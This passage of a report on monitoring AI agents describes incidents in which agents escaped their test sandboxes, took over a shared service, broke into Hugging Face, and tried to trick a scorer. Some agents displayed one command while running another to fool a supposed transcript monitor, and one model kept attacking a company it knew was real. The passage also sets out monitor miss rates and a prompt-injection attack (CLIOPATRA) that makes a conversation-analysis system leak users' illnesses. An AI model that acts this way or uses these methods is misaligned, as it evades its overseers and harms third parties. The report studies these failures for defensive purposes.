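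The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. An operator cannot assume that its own sessions resemble the easier test. The software developer Simon Willison thinks auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he noted that it would still have failed to prevent 11% of the cases in Anthropic's later comparison.

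The clerk's email would probably pass auto mode's classifier, which tests whether the user authorised an action, because the clerk authorised this one. Auto mode mainly protects users from their agents' mistakes. The wholesaler's rule about unfamiliar accounts works better here because the wholesaler needs protection from one of its own users.

Small per-call error rates also add up over a session. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives a five-call session a 2% chance of at least one false block, and a 200-call session a 55% chance. Auto mode therefore lets the agent continue after a block and look for a safer method. It stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

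A check after the session can use the full record and take its time. The misuse benchmark offers a way to measure the cost of that delay. For each harmful session it defines a harm window,

W = [E, O_exec]

where E is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and O_exec is the tool call that carries out the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. A flag before E interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and a flag after O_exec is too late to prevent the act. The median window was ten messages when a user had split a harmful request into parts, and only two when the harmful instruction came from a tool's result.

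Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at recognising harmful sessions. When the harmful instructions were in tool results, these monitors ranked a harmful session above a harmless one 99% of the time, compared with 52%, hardly better than chance, for monitors that judged the content of the conversation. But when users had split their requests, all 17 monitor configurations were poor at raising the first flag inside the window. An operator that wants to block actions in time therefore cannot rely on a score that credits a flag anywhere in the session.

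In the clerk's session, an alert can stop the email only if it comes before the runtime sends it. A check at the end of the session would be too late for that, but the wholesaler could still prevent the loss by sending customer 208 the right account number before the customer paid. A late alert about a leaked file would be much less useful, because nobody can recall the file.

### Choosing which actions a model examines

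Having a language model examine every action before it runs is thorough but takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a design that uses less compute by having fixed rules choose which actions the model examines. Some rules match a single pending action, such as a command or message containing a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data reaching the agent and then an outgoing transfer.

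When a rule matches, the system pauses the action and sends an auditing model the task, a description of the rule and the agent's most recent records. The model returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action, shuts the agent down and keeps the model's explanation as an incident report.

The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They started with one broad rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out. The same language model that served as the auditor also studied the missed cases and false alerts, then proposed new rules and new audit instructions. The system accepted a proposal only if it raised the score

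J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

TPR is the recall, and FPR is the false-positive rate. C is the average number of tokens the audits use per run, C₀ is its starting value, and λ, set at 0.1, is the weight given to token use. Halving the token use therefore counts as much as raising recall by five percentage points.

This score weights a percentage point of false alerts the same as a percentage point of recall. For the wholesaler, one point of false alerts means 999 sessions flagged wrongly, while one point of recall means one more session flagged correctly. The wholesaler would need to weight false alerts much more heavily before using the score to tune its own rules.

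The main test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks. The agents had done something harmful in 81 of the runs.

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Initial rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
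| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning nearly doubled detection and cut token use by more than half. Compared with an audit of every action, the tuned system used 69% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alerts, but it missed more harmful runs. For 100,000 runs of this length, it would need about 1.5 billion tokens instead of 4.8 billion.

In the test, 59 of the tuned system's 63 flags were correct. If only 100 of the wholesaler's 100,000 sessions were harmful, the system would raise 73 true alerts and about 5,900 false ones at the same error rates, so only 1.2% of its alerts would be correct. That might be tolerable if an alert only asked a person to take a second look, but it would be much harder to justify shutting down 5,900 harmless agents a month.

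The audit of every action detected ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules had not selected the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, without the button's text, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently to flag the run.

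Anthropic's safety filters rejected 4.3% of the tuned system's audit requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the auditing model, apparently because the logs contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as a detection. This is sensible, since 14 of the 15 rejections concerned harmful runs, but 14 of the 59 detections depended on it. Without those 14, recall could fall as low as 55.6%. If an operator relied on rejections, its detection rate would change whenever the provider adjusted its filters, and its reviewers would get alerts with no explanation.

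The false-positive rate is also uncertain. On a separate set with 33 harmless runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of them, four times the rate in the main test. The researchers had excluded runs on which the benchmark's two methods of labelling harm disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. The main test also replayed recorded runs, so it does not show how a live agent would respond to a block. In two simulations with several agents working together, the system detected all 20 attacks, raised no false alerts in 20 harmless runs and saved more than 80% of the tokens. However, those harmless runs contained almost nothing that could trigger the rules, while real accounts departments handle bank details all day.

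### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its employees use. The monitor, a version of its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reviewed 99.9% of their traffic after the fact. Its review covered everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The system graded cases by severity and sent the more serious ones to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents too eager to work around restrictions in order to finish a task, but no real case of sabotage or of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

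Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local set-ups, so it is not a random sample. Employees with unusual set-ups may also give their agents unusual work or access, which could make problems more common there than in the monitored traffic.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with the problems that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of those problems, and others that employees had not reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give the miss rate. Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 sessions, and employees reported only the ten most obvious cases. A monitor that flagged those ten and 40 more would catch everything employees reported and still miss half of all the cases. If the ten reports were a random sample of the misbehaviour, catching all ten would make a miss rate above about 26% unlikely. But employees report what they happen to notice, and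 a problem that is obvious to a busy programmer is probably easy for the monitor to detect too. To estimate the miss rate, OpenAI would have to examine randomly chosen sessions that the monitor had not flagged.

One objection to this choice of monitor was that people monitor AI models because they do not fully trust them, so it seems odd to give the job to a model of the same kind. A scheming model might not report another copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that such collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it. He still thought it best to rely mainly on the most capable models, because the misbehaviour seen so far came mostly from models trying too hard to complete the task. OpenAI also checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

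This reply is reasonable for the failures that OpenAI had seen, because a separate monitor has no obvious reason to protect an agent that cuts corners to finish its task. The reply is weaker against a model that hides its aims, because the evidence that models are not scheming comes partly from those same monitors. Older models help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models from the same company may well make some of the same ones.

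A monitor can also be too lenient without collusion. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that language models judge an action safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves than when the same action is not attributed to them. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weaker for actions by other models or people. This supports OpenAI's use of several monitors and is a reason not to let the wholesaler's reminder agent approve its own emails.

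By October OpenAI had expanded the system into four layers, described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The lowest layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal computations. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. To check what the probes miss, the company also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they clear, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

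A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. For sensitive work, a further check compares the conversation with network logs and other outside evidence. The most urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some pause the agent's work automatically.

Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all of this traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the claim to every internal deployment that uses tools. Full coverage means that a monitor examines every session, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may still miss misbehaviour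 and that findings from its researchers' work may not apply elsewhere.

OpenAI handles customers' sessions differently, partly for privacy reasons. When the monitor flags one, OpenAI does not routinely pass it to its own human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security staff. Unless the wholesaler turns that option on, an alert about the clerk's session might go only to the clerk.

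## What have real incidents shown about monitoring?

By spring 2026, OpenAI was monitoring almost everything its internal coding agents did. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. Those agents were taking a hacking test in OpenAI's research systems, where the company had done much less of this monitoring.

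Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by its own models during tests. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers people who used its models to attack others.

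| What happened | Setting | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission | Training and other research | By 26 May 2026 | An OpenAI team, at about the same time | Short, but the agents carried on |
| OpenAI's agents took over a shared internal service | Test | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Test | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 2 days; 9 days |
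| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Test | April (earliest) | Anthropic, 23–24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| A group used Claude against some fifty organisations | Deployment | Not published | Anthropic, by August | Unknown |
| Criminals used a company's stolen key to Claude | Deployment | Not published | Not published | About 3 weeks of use |

These delays are weak evidence about the average incident, because the companies chose what to publish. Anthropic calls its misuse cases notable and novel rather than typical. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The published cases also exclude incidents that nobody has noticed.

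### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computer environment supposed to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. But OpenAI's agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and they found uses for it that nobody had intended.

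In May, during training, an agent left a note on this service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access around that time.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents had gained administrator control of the service a day earlier, and they kept it until their heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July.

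On 5 July responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down. They rebuilt it the next day with tighter restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see why it mattered. Yet its responders had identified the board more than a week before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings as well as a failure to notice them. The alert of 27 June came one day after the takeover and two weeks before the break-in. Most of the delay came after the alert, so a faster detector would have helped OpenAI very little.

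One likely reason is that a network scan is normal for an agent taking a hacking test. If the wholesaler's reminder agent started scanning the network, the alert would be much harder to dismiss.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert, about unusual activity in its systems, which had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. The companies made the connection to the attack by comparing their records. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials responders had found, and that the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in its investigation.

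OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, so OpenAI's new response rule is at least as important as the new monitor. Under this rule, staff are expected to pause the activity after one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

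METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, so OpenAI is the only source for the history of missed warnings. The company had little reason to invent failures, but outsiders cannot tell whether there were more.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic found break-ins by its models because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching the stored transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. They involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

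The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three or four months before Anthropic carried out a two-day search. The search was quick because Anthropic knew exactly what to look for. Until then, it had no reason to suspect that these runs could reach the internet. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic concludes that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that either company could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

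The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, but Anthropic learned of this only from its own review. A provider therefore cannot count on the organisations its agents might harm to detect incidents as quickly as Hugging Face did.

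### What the full text revealed

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The text also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking online for solutions to the test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so searching for the correct answer would have made little sense. A record of which files the agents opened at Hugging Face would look much the same under either explanation.

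Anthropic's transcripts were useful for a similar reason. One model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The third concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic argues from this that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anyone disputing this would need the same transcripts and have to decide how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

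Even these unusually rich records had gaps. OpenAI's transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To test for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But some transcripts ended early or had lost material when a sandbox was reset, so the dataset contained only slightly more than 90% of that activity.

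Some of the records were also false. The agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they worked out how to display one command while running another. METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests like this one, though it acknowledges it might have missed subtler ones.

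OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two companies' investigators may have been describing different runs or logs. Both accounts could also be true of the same log if some tool results were already false when they were recorded and nobody altered the log afterwards. A hash chain would not detect that those results were false.

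A more familiar problem is that agents can change records after they are written. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages to any important extent, but could not rule it out. An earlier copy, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have settled the question.

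Volume was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and described an agent's deceptive act too charitably in another. METR found no case in which the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Keeping complete records made the investigation possible, but the findings still depended on a model that the investigators did not fully trust.

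### From tests to customers' agents

OpenAI could give METR so much text because the tests were its own. It supplied the model, ran the agents and wrote their instructions, so it held the records that a provider, an operator and a user would normally hold separately. If the wholesaler's agent broke into another company, investigators would need the wholesaler's cooperation as well as the provider's. OpenAI's tests also involved no customer's debts or emails. The usefulness of full text in these investigations is therefore good evidence for keeping it in tests, but does not establish that providers should keep the full text of customers' use.

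The models' behaviour may not carry over to ordinary deployments either. Both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do. The main OpenAI model was a research prototype trained to be highly persistent, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for its commercial coding agent could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. It also found that a reviewing model available to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Anthropic likewise says its usual safeguards would have blocked its models' behaviour. These are the companies' own assessments, made after the incidents.

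However, normal safeguards did not keep determined people from misusing the commercial products. Anthropic's September report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators (GTG-10007, in the company's naming) who used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations. They obtained students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to them. One of their projects ran for at least a month. Anthropic does not say in its account when the campaign began or when the company noticed it, so the account is not evidence of how quickly deployed monitoring works.

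### Connecting one session to another

The espionage group divided its work into several parallel projects, including reconnaissance, malware and the collection of public documents. A lead agent split some of the tasks further and passed the pieces to many sub-agents. The group also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that a new session could continue where the last had stopped.

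Some of these tasks, such as summarising a public defence document, would look harmless on their own. Anthropic connected the projects and identified two of the operators as undergraduates, but it does not explain how. The shared tools and the group's saved notes presumably helped, since the same names and instructions would have kept reappearing in the text.

This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in February that it had no reliable way to link API requests into sessions. An investigator who already has a suspect can spend days following names and accounts, but a monitor would have to make the same connections across all customers before anyone knows whom to suspect.

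METR also needed such connections, because a single transcript could show that an agent had joined the attack but not how the whole group was organised. The investigators matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and found that one agent had directed much of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received tasks that could be traced back to that agent, directly or through others.

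The choice of transcripts affected what METR could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later supplied nearly 1,200, with some overlap, which it found by searching for any contact with the main message board. METR says the second set substantially deepened its understanding. An investigator who keeps only the sessions that triggered an alert may therefore lose the ones that explain how the incident began.

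Account names are an unreliable way to link sessions, because criminals also steal access. In one case in Anthropic's September report, attackers used a company's stolen API key (the password that lets its software call the model) for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the rightful owners. A provider that groups requests by account would attribute the thief's requests to the customer.

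If someone stole the wholesaler's key, the provider might count 430,000 requests in a month when the wholesaler's own log contained 400,000. Failed and repeated requests could explain a small difference, but are unlikely to explain one of 30,000. If both companies kept a count and someone compared them, they could discover the problem without reading any prompts.

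## What can aggregated records show, and how private are they?

The two monthly request counts that could expose a stolen key are aggregated records, meaning figures or summaries that cover many sessions and replace the records of individual sessions. Providers can also aggregate by subject. If a provider reported that 2% of agent sessions concern overdue invoices, researchers would learn something about how businesses use agents without anyone learning who owes the wholesaler money. But someone has to read the sessions to calculate the 2%, and a more detailed description of the sessions is more likely to identify someone.

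Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations, with its model Claude reading them. The system sorts the conversations into clusters by subject and shows analysts only a description and a count for each cluster. They used it on a million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude's chat service.

### From conversations to clusters

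Clio's published results exclude business customers, so they would not include the clerk's session, but it will do as an example.

1. Extraction. A small language model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions forbid names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details. For the clerk's session, the answer might be "The user asked for reminders to customers with overdue invoices."
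2. Clustering. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then chooses k central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Minimum size. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
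4. Summary. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions also forbid private information.
5. Privacy check. A model grades each description from 1 (names or other identifying details) to 5 (only general information). Clio removes clusters with a grade of 1 or 2.

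Clio then arranges the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a topic as specific as help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly to include anything that could identify a small group or particular organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. A description that pointed to the wholesaler should therefore fail the check.

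The system is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Agent sessions are often much longer than chats, so analyzing the wholesaler's 100,000 monthly sessions would cost more, but still far less than paying people to read for 8,300 hours.

### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by generating 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects and checking whether it could recover the original categories. It placed 94% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. They tested privacy by running Clio on 5,000 real conversations and grading the material after each stage. None of the clusters that passed every stage contained private information, but the users were having ordinary conversations and nobody was trying to make the system leak.

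The 94% applies only to the subject of a conversation. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies with Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 chats, and METR studied a similar number of Claude Code conversations. The researchers received clusters and counts but no conversations. The Stanford group found, for example, that people delegated consequential work to Claude in more than half of the conversations, a result it had not expected from earlier research.

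Results like this depend on how the researcher words the question, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the conversations behind a category. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

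Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how such errors arise. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one unless it can answer "nothing". Claude also tends to overstate minor problems, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of chats cover several subjects, but Clio assigns each chat to only one cluster. The accuracy tests in the original paper did not cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Clio is therefore better at finding out what people do than at measuring how often they do it, and Anthropic advises researchers to use classifiers with fixed categories for the latter.

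### A million tool calls

For its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its API traffic. The company could not link the calls into sessions, so Claude examined each one separately and judged whether the agent had any safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and published averages for some of them.

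According to these judgements, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering.

Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. When its staff checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. For example, an agent that moderates a forum handles text written by people who have no control over the agent. Because Claude often overestimated human involvement, Anthropic also expects that direct human oversight covered at most 80% of calls.

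These figures are upper bounds only if Claude's mistakes are the only source of error. The true share of supervised calls could also be higher, because Anthropic cannot see whether a person reviews an agent's work later.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so three of the clerk's five calls would qualify. The figure is also a poor guide to how many jobs include an irreversible step. If a coding agent edits files 199 times and then deletes a database that has no backup, the job as a whole is irreversible even though only 0.5% of its calls are.

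Most clusters had low average risk. The riskiest included the theft of access keys through hidden backdoors (6.0), which may well have been a security test, and the retrieval of patients' medical records (4.4). Cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. But an average can hide a dangerous call among harmless ones. If 49 calls in a cluster score 1 and one scores 10, the cluster's average is below 1.2.

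Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

The second explanation comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks that need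 more correction. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. All these figures were collected before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, so the approval figures come from a time when the product asked for permission much more often than it does now.

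### What minimum sizes hide

A minimum cluster size protects privacy because a description that fits 50 users does not identify any one of them. It also removes rare uses from the results. In the agent study, Anthropic excluded clusters with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers, which partly explains why there were few high-risk, high-autonomy clusters.

Suppose the provider samples one million of the 100 million conversations held in the period under study, and the minimum is 50 conversations. A use would have to occur in about 5,000 conversations to have an even chance of appearing. If it came from only a few accounts, it would fail the account minimum no matter how often it occurred. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio does not help find a single case of extreme misuse.

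Rare misuse can also be hidden in a larger cluster. The clerk's session would probably be grouped with thousands of harmless ones under a title such as "Send payment reminders to customers". Nothing in the title, description or count would suggest that one of the emails contained the wrong bank account.

For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic tells customers that Clio focuses on broad patterns and never analyses a particular person's behaviour, but that describes the research version.

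The safety version of Clio has found misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Clio can group such requests even when their wording differs too much for a text search to match them.

Anthropic also used Clio to find systematic errors in its alerts. For each cluster, it compared the share of conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged with Claude's separate score for how concerning the conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged job applications, possibly because of the personal details in them, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they had flagged only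 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Patterns like these are hard to find by reviewing alerts one at a time.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

An attacker can use the minimum size to learn about a particular person, as *CLIOPATRA* shows (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026; first released in March and since revised). Suppose someone has asked a chatbot about his symptoms and mentioned an earlier illness. The attacker knows his age, his gender and one symptom, and wants to learn what the illness was.

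If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 conversations that closely resemble the target's. Each uses prompt injection to give Clio's models hidden instructions. The extraction model is instructed to copy a passage word for word, and that passage instructs the summarising model to include any medical history in its description. If the target's conversation joins the cluster, the total reaches 50, and Clio publishes a description that contains the illness. Otherwise, the cluster is too small and Clio discards it. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the target's age, gender and symptom.

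The attacker needs access to the published descriptions and enough accounts to meet the account minimum. The researchers also assumed the attacker knew which models Clio used, the minimum cluster size and a list of 47 possible illnesses. They ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real chats from WildChat and 100 artificial medical conversations as targets. An attacker who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

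| Models running the copy of Clio | Planted chats joined the target's | Illness identified, with a guess when the search failed | Targets for which the search gave an answer | Correct answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a model that Clio's instructions were not designed for. With Claude, the attack gave an answer for only 17 of the 100 targets, but all 17 were correct. An attacker who had another language model read the descriptions, and guess where necessary, identified 39% of the illnesses with Claude and 81% with Qwen.

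Much of the failure occurred in the first stage. Claude was instructed to remove identifying details, but its extracted answers contained the target's gender in 53% of cases, the illness in 49% and the age in 22%. Without an attacker, the later stages would probably have hidden most of these details in large clusters.

Larger datasets made the attack much harder because the planted chats were less likely to be grouped with the target's. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude, the search returned an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All the answers were still correct, but there were only two at the largest size. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few users is a serious breach.

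When tested on 163 descriptions from which the attack had correctly extracted an illness, Clio's final privacy check rejected none. It gave more than half of them the top grade, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. A more powerful model did no better.

Human reviewers might notice a cluster about one man's symptoms, so the researchers also designed a less conspicuous version, which makes the summariser describe the cluster as a request for a paper on the link between COVID-19 and the target's illness. With Claude, the search succeeded about as often as in the original attack, but the share of descriptions containing the target's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%.

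The attack also works on other kinds of secret. In one test, it recovered the user's API key for 56 of 100 programming requests. But each request asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have made the extraction model more likely to keep it.

### Anthropic's response and a privacy audit

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. The company was considering better filters at the extraction and summary stages, and tighter limits on access to the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filters will be enough, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions.

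In August, Anthropic published the results of an outside privacy audit along with the pilot data. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify people from the clusters. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially, which will also hide more of the rare uses. It also plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases and to try the auditors' method on future data before releasing it.

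The audit did not test CLIOPATRA, because the auditors worked from finished clusters and could not plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic separately judged this type of attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. The company reveals the sampling period only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling, form a cluster and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic had considered planted conversations and malicious researchers, but not the two together.

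Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. If 250,000 conversations are sampled from 100 million, each has a one in 400 chance of being included. The attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues point out that malicious users reportedly already send Claude traffic on a large scale, but planting more conversations would not raise the one in 400 chance that the target's own conversation is sampled. The protection would be much weaker in a study that used every conversation on a narrow subject, such as a rare disease.

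OpenAI's system leaves less room for such an attack. Annamalai and colleagues, who have not attacked it, report that it assigns conversations to predefined labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. An attacker might still add fake users to reach that minimum, but the results cannot reveal an illness that isn't among the labels. Predefined labels also cannot show uses that nobody expected, and finding those was one of the main reasons for building Clio.

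### Differential privacy

None of the changes Anthropic has announced would give a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise so that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the randomised process that produces the published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

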